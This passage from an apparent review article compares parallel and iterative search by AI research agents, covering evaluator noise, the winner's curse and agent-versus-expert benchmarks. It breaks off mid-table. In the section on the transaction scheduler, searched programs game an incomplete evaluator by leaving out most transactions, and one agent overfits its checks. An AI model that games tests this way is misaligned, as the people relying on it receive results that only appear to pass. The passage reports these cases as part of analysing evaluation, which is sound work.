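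The measured results are also uncertain, because Wang and colleagues had only 10 or 11 team runs per task. Their estimate of the expected best of ten teams therefore depends only on the best one or two results they observed.

### When sharing beats separate attempts

Other groups report larger benefits from sharing, on problems where one agent's discovery lets every agent move to the next step. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) used ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small grid games in which players must work out the controls, rules and goal without instructions. Each level builds on the ones before. Newer models solve the games easily, so the researchers chose an older one, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents in a team recorded findings, failures and scores in shared files, and the researchers instructed each agent to start with a different approach.

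| Agents | Games solved, independent | Games solved, sharing | Independent agents needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

The comparison covers 25 games, but teams of five finished only four of them. In one of those, a single agent failed in all 64 trials, while teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. A single agent might still be able to finish that game occasionally, since 64 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 4.6% per trial. Five independent attempts at that rate would succeed 21% of the time, still far below 65%, so sharing made a large difference.

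Because its members communicated, a team of five wrote nearly twice as much as five independent agents, but independent agents would have needed 4.9 times as many tokens as the team to match its success rate. Independent agents were ahead for roughly the first 400,000 output tokens per agent, because the teams had put effort into coordination that had not yet improved their results.

The advantage extended to a small machine learning research problem, compressing a program that recognizes handwritten digits while keeping it at least 99.4% accurate. The best team of four agents, using GPT-5.6 Sol for 96 hours, got it down to 1,957 bytes. The best independent agent reached 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution is 2,461 bytes. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, two agents that shared results did no better than two that worked separately. Park and colleagues think this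 is because those tasks give no dependable score along the way. Without such a score, agents can't tell whether a teammate's approach is worth adopting, and may drop a good solution for a bad one.

*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested sharing on a problem set by Anthropic, which is to make a piece of low-level code run in as few processor cycles as possible. Agents had a shared folder of past attempts, notes and reusable tools, and they decided what to read, what to try and when to ask for a score. Periodic reminders prompted them to write up what they had learned and to change direction when they got stuck. All the searches below used Claude Opus 4.6.

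| Search | Cycles (lower is better) | Evaluations | Evaluations that improved the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result before CORAL | 1,363 | | |
| OpenEvolve | 2,740 | 363 | 3% |
| CORAL, one agent | 1,350 | 56 | 43% |
| CORAL, four agents | 1,103 | 596 | 9% |

Four agents cut the cycle count by 18% compared with one, but they used more than ten times as many evaluations, so part of the gain comes from more search. The single agent did far better than OpenEvolve with less than a sixth of the evaluations OpenEvolve used. Qu and colleagues attribute this to letting the agent study earlier attempts and choose its own next step, which brings its search closer to guided iteration.

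How agents share results also matters. Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager that assigned work and collected reports. On three tasks, the managed teams did worse than both teams with a forum and independent agents. On a task about tracing groundwater pollution, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while teams with a forum averaged 76.5. Workers had to wait for the manager and did not learn directly from each other.

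A central planner can work in other settings. In *ODSA* (Meng and Zhang, 2026), one model repeatedly chooses whether to ask for a new solution, combine existing ones or accept an answer. This raised accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions, by 4.7 to 18.0 percentage points over a single direct call to the same model. The comparison doesn't show how much simply repeating attempts with the same amount of computing would have raised accuracy.

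### Why no fixed ratio follows

The studies agree that a mixture of breadth and depth usually does better than either alone, and that sharing helps when agents have time to use what they learn and a score they can use to judge whether it is any good. They do not agree on a ratio, and ratios would be hard to compare because breadth means something different in each study. In Xing and colleagues' study, all the candidates in a round descend from the same program. Oved and colleagues' runs share nothing after the start, while Wang and colleagues' teams share a great deal internally but nothing with other teams.

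The right amount of breadth also depends on how often a small change improves the result. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran six research agents three times on each of 18 machine learning problems, giving them the same model, code editor and budget of 100 experiments per run. It measured improvement on held-out data as a share of the metric's full range. Karpathy's Autoresearch, which makes one change at a time and keeps it only if the score improves, averaged 0.192. The AI Scientist v2, which uses an elaborate tree search, averaged 0.193. An earlier version of the AI Scientist, which generates a batch of ideas at the start and pursues each one separately, averaged 0.132.

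The top two agents nearly tied overall but differed widely on individual problems. On a problem about protecting the privacy of training data, Autoresearch scored 0.575 and the tree search 0.482. On one about learning from unlabeled images, they scored 0.003 and 0.113. Zou and colleagues divided the problems by how often changes had led to improvements. Autoresearch came first where improvements were common and sixth of seven agents where they were rare. They made this division after seeing the results, so it supports their explanation but doesn't test it independently.

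Here too, the number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried had almost no correlation with its final score (0.01). Agents that moved further from the starting code did slightly better, as did agents that kept their changes to a few directions.

Nobody knows in advance how common improvements will be on a new problem, so it makes sense to let the search adjust its own breadth. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does this by changing how many programs it requests in a single model call. The search starts with five. If three calls in a row produce nothing worth keeping, it requests two more per call, up to seven. If all three produce something worth keeping, it requests two fewer, down to one. Requesting several programs at once also saves the expense of resending the same background material. Yang and colleagues report better and steadier results than comparable systems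 achieved for the same spending on model calls.

Zou and colleagues' seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch, follows a similar idea. It runs exactly like Autoresearch until the score has stopped improving for a set number of experiments, then splits into several branches that start from its best results so far. This reverses the order that worked for Sakarvadia and colleagues, who began wide and then narrowed. But Autoresearch starts from an established baseline that small changes can often improve, whereas a search for a new algorithm may start from a program of the wrong kind. AdaptiveSearch averaged 0.208, the highest of the seven, and finished in the top two both where improvements were common and where they were rare. Its lead in head-to-head comparisons was small: it beat the other agents 58.6% of the time, compared with 56.2% each for Autoresearch and the tree search.

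## When the highest score is not the best solution

A search normally ends by keeping the candidate with the highest score. If the scores contain errors, that candidate is probably both better and luckier than the others, so its score overstates its quality. Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. Selection error is the gap between the chosen candidate's score and its true quality.

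### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose a search produces models whose true accuracy is normally distributed, with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The test adds normally distributed random noise, also with a standard deviation of 2 points, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or 2.83 points. Because true accuracy and noise vary equally, on average half of the top-scoring model's lead over the mean comes from higher true accuracy and half from noise.

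| Candidates | Winner's measured score | Winner's true accuracy | True accuracy if the test were exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 10 | 74.4% | 72.2% | 73.1% |
| 100 | 77.1% | 73.5% | 75.0% |
| 1,000 | 79.2% | 74.6% | 76.5% |

The selection error grows from 2.2 points with ten candidates to 4.6 with 1,000. The winner's true accuracy also rises, so extra candidates still help, but with an exact test the search would reach 73.5% after about 16 candidates instead of 100. For very large searches, testing k candidates with this much noise yields roughly the same true accuracy as testing √k candidates exactly, because √(2 ln k)/√2 equals √(2 ln √k).

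*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a general formula for the expected selection error, (1 − h²)σκ. Here h² is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences, σ is the standard deviation of those scores, and κ is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. In the example, h² is ½. If noise made up nine-tenths of the variance, the same share of the winner's apparent lead would be luck.

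Noise affects which candidate is chosen only if it differs between candidates. An unusually hard set of test questions, for example, lowers every score and leaves the choice unchanged. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured this effect in automated searches for machine learning models by comparing the highest test score in each search with the test score of the candidate that did best on validation. At the largest search budget, the difference was 0.27 percentage points, about a fifth of the 1.30 points that a formula assuming independent errors allows.

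### Exact, noisy and incomplete evaluators

An evaluator can be wrong in different ways, and the remedy depends on which one applies.

| Evaluator | Example | What happens when the same candidate takes the test again |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | A proof checker, or careful timing of a program | The result stays the same and is right |
| Noisy | Accuracy on a small validation set | The score changes, and averaging over fresh tests reduces the error |
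| Incomplete | Software tests that miss some bugs | A wrong candidate passes again |

If the evaluator is exact, the earlier best-of-k formulas apply unchanged. Noise in the scores lowers the returns to search, but more testing can restore them. If the evaluator is incomplete, a larger search can make the outcome worse, because it has more chances to find a candidate that scores well for the wrong reason.

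### Noise in the search for agent scaffolds

In addition to the tests on mathematical problems described earlier, Gideoni and colleagues used search methods to design scaffolds for the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Each scaffold could call a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, up to ten times per question. ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and the older system ADAS each tried about 50 to 90 scaffolds. The validation score came from the 30 questions of the 2024 competition, each asked three times.

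On the 2025 questions, the winning scaffolds from all three searches scored more than 10 points lower. The researchers also wrote a simple scaffold by hand that asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer. This majority vote lost only about 5 points and beat every searched scaffold on the 2025 questions.

The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would explain a fall of about 5 points in every score. Noise can explain the rest. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a scaffold's accuracy to 0.5 points takes more than 60 repetitions of each question. That implies a standard deviation of at least 2.2 points with three repetitions. If 50 scaffolds were all equally good, noise of that size would make the highest-scoring one look about 5 points better than it was.

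The researchers then scored the winning scaffolds again with ten repetitions, and the scaffolds' accuracy on the 2024 questions also fell. The new scores showed no clear difference between independent sampling and ShinkaEvolve, although independent sampling had seemed ahead before.

### Re-testing the best candidates

A fresh test of the winner gives an unbiased estimate of its quality. Fresh tests of several top candidates can also improve the choice. In the invented example with 100 candidates, an exact second test of the ten highest scorers would raise the true accuracy of the chosen candidate from 73.5% to about 74.8%. Exact tests of all 100 would raise it to 75.0%.

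Gideoni and colleagues recommend such a two-stage test for scaffolds, in which every scaffold gets a short test and the top 20% get a longer one. This takes about half as much testing as giving the longer test to all of them. They chose among the finalists by estimating how likely each was to beat all the others in a single run. With this testing, independent sampling found a scaffold that did better than any from the original searches and about as well as a majority vote of ten answers, a design that a person can write in a few minutes.

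Testing and searching draw on the same budget. With a budget of 100 tests in the invented example, testing 100 candidates once gives a true accuracy of 73.5%, testing 50 twice gives 73.7%, and testing 25 four times gives 73.5%. Accuracy falls noticeably, to 72.9%, only when ten candidates are tested ten times each. This assumes that producing candidates uses none of the budget. If each one requires a training run, it is better to test fewer candidates more thoroughly.

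Hu and Tang studied the same trade-off by having small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, the model proposed four rewrites, and the program kept the best if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of questions. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 fresh questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. The larger set also led to better instructions for sorting questions into categories, but not for grade-school mathematics.

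Checking the winning rewrite on separate questions did not help in Hu and Tang's experiment. They chose a rewrite of the instructions on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. The resulting instructions were 1.6 points worse than those from keeping the highest scorer, although that difference could be due to chance. Splitting the questions leaves fewer for choosing the rewrite.

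A small test set can even be a reasonable use of the budget. GEPA, a program that improves instructions by studying failures, could try about ten times as many changes with 16 validation questions as with 256, and its real gains were about as large. But its scores were badly inflated. On the sorting task, they rose by 38.8 points when the real gain was 19.2. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

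### The gap between validation and test scores on MLE-bench

Agents in Kaggle competitions face the same problem because they choose their submission by its validation score. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran several agents on MLE-bench Lite for 24 hours per competition. AIDE's validation scores kept improving throughout, but its medal rate leveled off and then fell slightly.

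To find where the loss occurred, the researchers took the finished searches and chose each submission by its test score instead. Medal rates rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. For the two agents with more elaborate search methods, this worked as well as using test scores to guide the entire search. The agents had found medal-winning solutions but submitted others. Some of the gain is luck, because picking the highest of many test scores also selects for noise in the test set.

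Allowing three submissions, chosen by validation score, recovered about 10 points. Selection matters most when a search ends with several unrelated solutions. In the earlier comparison of session lengths, choosing by validation score hurt independent attempts much more than one long session.

Toledo and colleagues described the gap as overfitting, meaning the agents had adapted their solutions to the validation data. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, attributes the gap to noise instead. Agents had been scoring their own work, often on a different split of the data for each candidate, so a lucky split could make a weaker candidate score highest. Bugs in the agents' scoring code also sometimes produced perfect scores.

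AIRA2 scores every candidate on the same hidden tenth of the training data and keeps another hidden tenth for the final choice. On 30 competitions, it beat an average of 71.8% of human entries after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72. Without the hidden data, it beat 56.8% and 56.3%, so two more days of search gained nothing. Choosing the submission by the scores that had guided the search worked almost as well as using the second hidden tenth, which is good evidence against overfitting. Comparing the results with and without hidden data can't separate the effects of random noise and scoring bugs, because the hidden-data procedure removed both.

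Overfitting can still be severe when there is little validation data. *cua-speedrun* (2026) describes a coding agent that searched for ways to predict a model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on only 32. Over 34 methods, the agent cut the prediction error on the six models it could check against from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh, unseen model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. One unseen model is a small test, but the difference is large. Because the agent revised its methods after seeing each score, it could fit the quirks of the six models far more closely than 34 independent guesses would.

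### A scheduler that skipped 99 transactions in 100

In the 40-run comparison of evolutionary systems by Oved and colleagues, one task had an incomplete evaluator. The task was to order 100 database transactions so that they finish as quickly as possible. The evaluator checked that the program's list was a valid ordering of the transactions it contained, but not that it contained all 100.

AdaEvolve found a program that scheduled one transaction and left out the other 99. The program scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result. OpenEvolve's best program scored 4,973 by dropping about 45 transactions from one of its three workloads. EvoX's best program scheduled every transaction and scored the lowest of the three, at 4,386.

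Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the extreme shortcut. The pass@k formula applies to exploits as well as solutions. If each run has a 5% chance of finding the shortcut, the chance that at least one run finds it is 14% with three runs and 87% with 40. A study with the usual one to three runs would probably have missed it. Oved and colleagues re-scored the best program from every run on new workloads to reduce noise, but the shortcut kept its high score. Removing it requires a check that every transaction appears in the schedule.

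### False positives put a ceiling on resampling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, turned this problem into a general argument. Suppose a model writes programs until one passes a set of tests. On each attempt, it has a chance p of writing a correct program that passes and a chance f of writing a wrong one that passes. The chance that the accepted program is correct is then

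p / (p + f).

The formula does not include the number of attempts, so making more of them does not make the accepted program more likely to be correct. If p is 10% and f is 5%, the accepted program is correct two times in three, which is less often than a model that is right 70% of the time on its first attempt.

When tasks vary in difficulty, a solution that passes the tests on a later attempt is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues worked this out with figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on short programming problems. The model has an 87% chance of success per attempt on 58% of the problems and a 13% chance on the rest. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table is calculated from these figures and covers only problems on which all earlier attempts failed the tests.

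| Attempt | Passes and is correct | Passes but is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 15% | 21% |

By the third attempt, mostly hard problems remain, and a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should stop after two attempts. If wrong programs do no harm, continuing raises the share of problems solved correctly from 56% to at most 72%, while pass@k approaches 100%.

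Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests of two programming benchmarks to select programs, and much larger sets of hidden tests to judge whether those programs were correct. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also cut off their decimals. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones, and in many cases no number of attempts would have let these models match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

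The ceiling does not apply to a proof checker, which accepts no wrong proofs. Otherwise, it depends on the tests, and most of the false positives came from problems with poor tests. The experiments also used short programs and models from 2024 or earlier, and the models could not keep improving a program after it had passed.

A better evaluator can raise the limit on what search achieves. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had models check their own answers and found sustained gains as they scaled up both sampling and checking, with Gemini 1.5 Pro's reasoning results rising above those of o1-preview. If the evaluator gives a score, researchers can also require a higher score before accepting an answer. *ROC-N-Reroll* proves that accuracy depends on how the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers change with that threshold. Where a stricter threshold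 removes wrong answers faster than right ones, drawing more samples can make up for the extra rejections.

In other tests, more sampling exposed the evaluator's mistakes. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* compared plain repeated sampling with searches that used a second model to choose which partial answers to continue. The guided searches beat repeated sampling when there were few samples. They did worse with many, because the second model sometimes ranked a good line of reasoning too low and discarded it.

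### When each evaluation is expensive

Some research questions can be answered only at large scale or after long training, such as whether a new optimizer still helps a model 100 times larger. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that even on the heavier Kaggle tasks, an agent that waits for each result can test only about 1 to 20 candidates a day. Frontier training runs take far longer, and few teams can afford to repeat one to see how much the result varies.

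*Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of how to correct for selection error in randomized experiments, finds that the bias is largest when samples are small, noise is high and the candidates are nearly tied. Using more test questions reduces one source of noise and takes little extra compute. But a trained model's quality also depends on its random starting weights, and averaging over those requires more training runs.

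Researchers usually test ideas on small models first. The difference between an idea's value at small and large scale acts like noise in the selection, but repeating the small test does not reduce it. If values at both scales are normally distributed with correlation r, the candidate that scores best at small scale will, on average, be r times as many standard deviations above the mean at large scale. With r = 0.5, the best of 1,000 candidates tested at small scale will average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean at large scale, about as good as the best of 12 tested at large scale. With r = 0.3, it will be no better than the best of four.

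Testing a few finalists at full scale recovers much of the loss. With r = 0.5, running 1,000 small tests and then retesting the ten best candidates at full scale gives a winner about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.5 for full-scale tests of ten random candidates. The search that produced Lion narrowed down its candidates in much the same way.

If the budget doesn't cover any full-scale tests, running more small ones is a poor substitute. With r = 0.3, the candidate that scores highest in a million small tests would still be slightly worse, on average, than the best of ten random candidates tested at full scale.

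## Parallel attempts compared with human experts who iterate

In 2024 the evaluation group METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks for comparing AI agents with human experts. The tasks were to:

- speed up a GPU program that computes running totals
- speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model
- repair a model after someone had scrambled its word representations
- use small training runs to predict the best settings for a larger one
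- build a language model without using division or exponentials
- turn the small model GPT-2 into a chatbot
- write a scaffold that helps GPT-3.5 solve programming contests in Rust.

METR scaled the scores so that the starting code earns 0 and a strong solution by the task's designers earns 1. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. Agents running on models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview worked in the same environments. On most tasks, both experts and agents could check their scores as they worked.

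METR gave the agents a total time budget, divided it into k separate runs and counted only the best one. For example, a 32-hour budget allows four runs of eight hours or 64 runs of half an hour. With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents.

Much of the agents' early lead came from speed. They wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, who probably spent much of the first two hours reading the code and setting up.

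### What the 32-hour figure measures

The human score at 32 hours is the best of several eight-hour attempts by different people, because no expert worked on a task for that long. Beyond eight hours, the human curve is therefore also a best-of-k curve. The experts' lead at 32 hours shows that choosing among several people's attempts improved the result more than choosing among many agent runs. One likely reason is that starting plans vary more between people than between repeated runs of one model.

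The evidence about iteration comes from the first eight hours, when the human curve tracks people's progress as they work. Over that period, the experts went from a quarter of the agents' score to slightly above it. Some of that rise only reflects the experts' slow start, and we can't tell from the data whether one person would have kept improving for another 24 hours.

Equal hours also had very unequal costs, since METR paid about $1,855 per expert attempt, while eight hours of an agent's model calls cost about $123. The money spent on one expert attempt would have covered about 15 agent runs. GPU time lowers this ratio because both experts and agents need it. If a task uses four GPUs at $2.50 per GPU-hour, each attempt costs $80 more and the ratio falls to about 9.5. An expert's eight hours would then cost as much as about 76 agent-hours. The experts' lead at eight hours was narrow, so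 the agents would probably have won a comparison at equal cost. The best of four experts would compare with about 300 agent-hours, far beyond the budgets in the 2024 results.

### More samples and newer models

In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, METR researchers writing as joelbkr say they expected agents' RE-Bench scores to level off as the number of attempts grew, and thought they saw this starting between 12 and 20 attempts. When they collected more runs, scores kept rising roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of attempts, which means the gain per attempt still shrank.

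The finding applies to separate attempts. According to joelbkr, the score within a single attempt typically levels off, even when time is plotted logarithmically. A scaffold could avoid this by restarting several times and keeping the highest score, because agents can usually see their scores on RE-Bench. That would turn a long run into a best-of-k search, which works only when the visible score is reliable.

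Newer models need far fewer attempts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page uses METR's run logs to report the share of runs that passed a fixed threshold.

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

Even if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same chance of success on every task, it would need about 38 attempts to match one by Opus 4.6. A better model was also worth many repeated attempts on MLE-bench. But these success rates don't update the 2024 comparison with experts, because they don't measure how far a run got beyond the threshold, and METR did not give people more time to match the stronger models. The tasks have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen discussions of them.

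Budgets differ on other benchmarks as well. On OpenAI's PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate machine learning papers, the best of three human attempts scored about twice as high as the best agent, but joelbkr points out that the people had four times as long.

### When both sides run one experiment at a time

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives people and models the same serial budget on eight unpublished tasks, in areas such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The person or model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, always Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 GPU, runs one experiment at a time, and can last at most 120 hours of elapsed time.

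Twenty-four experts took part, at least two on each task. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. They ran most of the 20 models six times per task.

The compute multiplier compares how much compute a human expert and a model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 GPU-hours and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. OpenAI's o1 had a multiplier of 0.07 and Opus 4.8 had 0.84. The best model, Opus 5.5, reached 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Neither the models nor the experts could run experiments in parallel, so Opus 5.5 beat the experts at guided iteration.

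The scoring favors the experts because it compares the best of at least two people with a model's average run. A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, while an expert attempt cost $9,123. A team could therefore make six runs with Opus 5.5 and keep the one with the best validation score for about $1,700, less than a fifth of the cost of one expert attempt.

The tasks probably favor models because they provide a quick and accurate score. Jaffe and Sherburn made harder versions of four tasks by withholding the scoring method and the validation data. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts had done the original versions, so 0.54 understates how well the model would compare with people under the same conditions.

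The experts were better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored single improvements smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also put several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

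Running more experiments did not raise efficiency in a further test. When Opus 4.8 wrote its own code instead of directing the coding agent, it made about three times as many training runs with the same GPU budget, but its multiplier was 0.80, about the same as before. Extra thinking may have helped more. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep working while experiments ran, until it wrote 200,000 tokens or the experiment finished. This made it an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, at 53% higher total cost, but the confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no gain.

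### Successive records in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun provides a much longer history of human work. Contributors compete to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. In an April account of the contest, METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors, who cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes in less than two years. Each record improves on the one before, so the search is deep, but it is also parallel because many people look for the next improvement at the same time.

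Much of the progress came from existing knowledge. By METR's classification, techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted techniques made it another 3.0 times faster, and new inventions another 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, the Muon optimizer, but a third of the later records did, as contributors used up the techniques they could borrow.

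Agents have had mixed success at reproducing and extending these records. In 2025 Meta researchers gave agents the code for one record and asked them to produce the next improvement, and the agents struggled even with detailed hints. By April 2026, four official records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate in originality, though the same is true of many recent human records. One of the agents found that the software had not been applying a setting for months, which people had missed.

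In July, METR (2026) compared the returns to human and agent spending on the speedrun. Two leading contributors estimated in interviews that they had spent 142 hours on six records, which together improved the time by 9.8%. From these interviews and a language model's estimates for other records, METR estimated that each 1% improvement cost about $2,500, or 16 hours of work. The cost stayed roughly constant as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. METR doubts that this would hold over a much wider range.

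METR then had six models start from record 78, each with 32 GPUs and up to $10,000 to spend over five days. The newer models kept improving roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their spending. In repeated tests of the final code, Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared. At METR's estimated rate for humans, $10,000 would buy an improvement of about 4%.

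METR calls the budget at which people overtake an agent its expenditure horizon. The estimate depends heavily on the cost of human progress.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

These curves are direct evidence that agents' returns can flatten sooner than people's. METR suggests that agents can find only some kinds of improvement and quickly run short of them, so a second run mostly finds the same ones again. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, largely combinations of the same few settings. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's was worth keeping.

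However, the two curves include different costs. METR left GPU time out of the human figure because the two contributors had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 each on all their records. GPU time made up 70% to 90% of the agents' costs in most runs. At those shares, the model calls in a $10,000 run cost $1,000 to $3,000, while 1.5% of progress costs $3,750 in human labor. Opus 4.8 could therefore have been ahead if GPU time were excluded for both. It was behind on total costs because it needed far more experiments than people did.

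The human figure also leaves out the work of people who tried but never set a record, and most of the research behind borrowed ideas. Including this work would raise the estimate of the effort behind human progress and lengthen the agents' horizons.

### Autoresearch with and without human ideas

Another track of the speedrun measures training steps instead of time, and contestants can change only the optimizer and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company, which builds tools for AI research, let Claude Code and Codex work on this track for two weeks. The agents made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 GPU-hours. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

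The agents were good at tuning settings and combining methods, but they depended on human ideas. Claude Code's best solution used Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a contributor had published. Claude Code found the variant only when Prime Intellect restarted it and it checked for new submissions. In a separate phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. Staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or get an agent to stop pursuing one method. The record therefore depended on human ideas and supervision as well as a very large search.

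Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a later test without internet access. The company made 153 runs with 18 models, starting from a solution that took 3,290 steps, when the best human claim was 2,600. It usually started at least three runs per model, each on eight GPUs, and continued the best one if it looked promising after 24 hours. The table shows how much of that gap each model closed.

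| Model | After 24 hours | Best result | Time to best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |

Fable 5 doubled its progress after the first day, gaining about 13 percentage points each time the run time doubled, compared with about 7 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Long runs by strong models can therefore keep producing gains well past the point where RE-Bench attempts leveled off. The company continued only promising runs, so the runs in the table are not typical.

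Prime Intellect compared models by time, number of experiments and output tokens, and Fable 5 and Opus 5 led on all three, so their lead did not come only from trying more things. Most models found similar ideas but differed in how they learned from results. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run or after a bug they had introduced themselves. Stronger models repeated tests with borderline results, removed parts that had stopped helping, and returned to failed ideas once the rest of the solution had changed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that made results worse separately but better together.

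None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The human record came from a community whose members could build on one another's published work, so the runs don't compare an agent with a single researcher. The agents could not access the community's work during the runs, but they had learned about many similar methods in training.

There is less evidence on the effect of adding parallel workers. SkyPilot's comparison of 16 GPUs with one included no human researchers. When METR moved its speedrun agents from one eight-GPU machine to four, the agents spent their model budget about twice as fast and seemed to try slightly more ambitious experiments. METR describes this as an informal observation and does not report whether the final results differed.

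### How people used random networks to design RegNet

People can also use the results of a parallel search to decide where to search next. In *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020), Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues at Facebook started with a space of about 10¹⁸ possible image networks. They trained 500 random networks from it for ten passes over the data and studied how the errors were distributed. When they saw a pattern, they restricted the space accordingly, drew another 500 networks, and checked whether the whole error distribution had improved or at least stayed the same.

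Making all stages of the network share certain settings, for example, simplified the space without making the networks worse. Requiring later stages to be at least as wide as earlier ones improved the typical network. The researchers then noticed that good networks tended to widen at a steady rate, so they replaced the separate width settings with a simple formula. After a few rounds, they had a space of about 3 × 10⁸ networks, called RegNet, in which six numbers describe each network.

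This was guided iteration with a breadth of 500. Each round took only about as much arithmetic as training five copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, for 100 passes through the training data, because the networks were small and trained briefly.

Radosavovic and colleagues compared RegNet with EfficientNet, a family that Google researchers had built by enlarging a network found through architecture search. With the same training recipe, EfficientNet was more accurate at the smallest sizes, while RegNet did better at larger sizes and ran up to five times faster on GPUs. The comparison is fair to the finished networks but doesn't control for the resources used to find them. It therefore shows that people could compete with an automated search by studying random samples of networks, but not that they used fewer resources.

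### Testing the value of hypotheses

In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) tried to make an agent iterate like a scientist. In each round, the agent had to state a hypothesis, predict the score, write code, test it and explain any difference from the prediction. When progress stalled, a second agent suggested a new way of looking at the problem. The task was to write a program that finds the short DNA patterns particular proteins bind to.

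The program produced by Smith's search scored 0.842 on a test of 132 proteins, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. STREME, a standard tool written by people, scored 0.803 and took 11 times as long. The search used about 2,100 model calls, which the paper contrasts with the two million programs that FunSearch generated for one mathematical problem.

That contrast is weak evidence about how efficient hypotheses are. The two searches worked on different problems and had no common target score. Smith used GLM-4.7, a much newer model than FunSearch's, and each call was a whole agent session that used 106,000 tokens on average. FunSearch's two million programs outnumber Smith's calls by 950 to one, but if each program took 500 tokens, they would have used a billion tokens in total, about four times Smith's 229 million. The costs were closer still, at a few hundred dollars for Smith and $800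 to $1,400 for FunSearch. Smith also rebuilt the test data, the feedback and the instructions after the first phase of the search stalled.

Smith then made a much better comparison, using the same model and task throughout. Smith ran each of ten versions of the agent loop ten times, with 15 rounds per run, and compared the results with the expected best of 15 independent attempts.

| Method | Score after 15 rounds or attempts |
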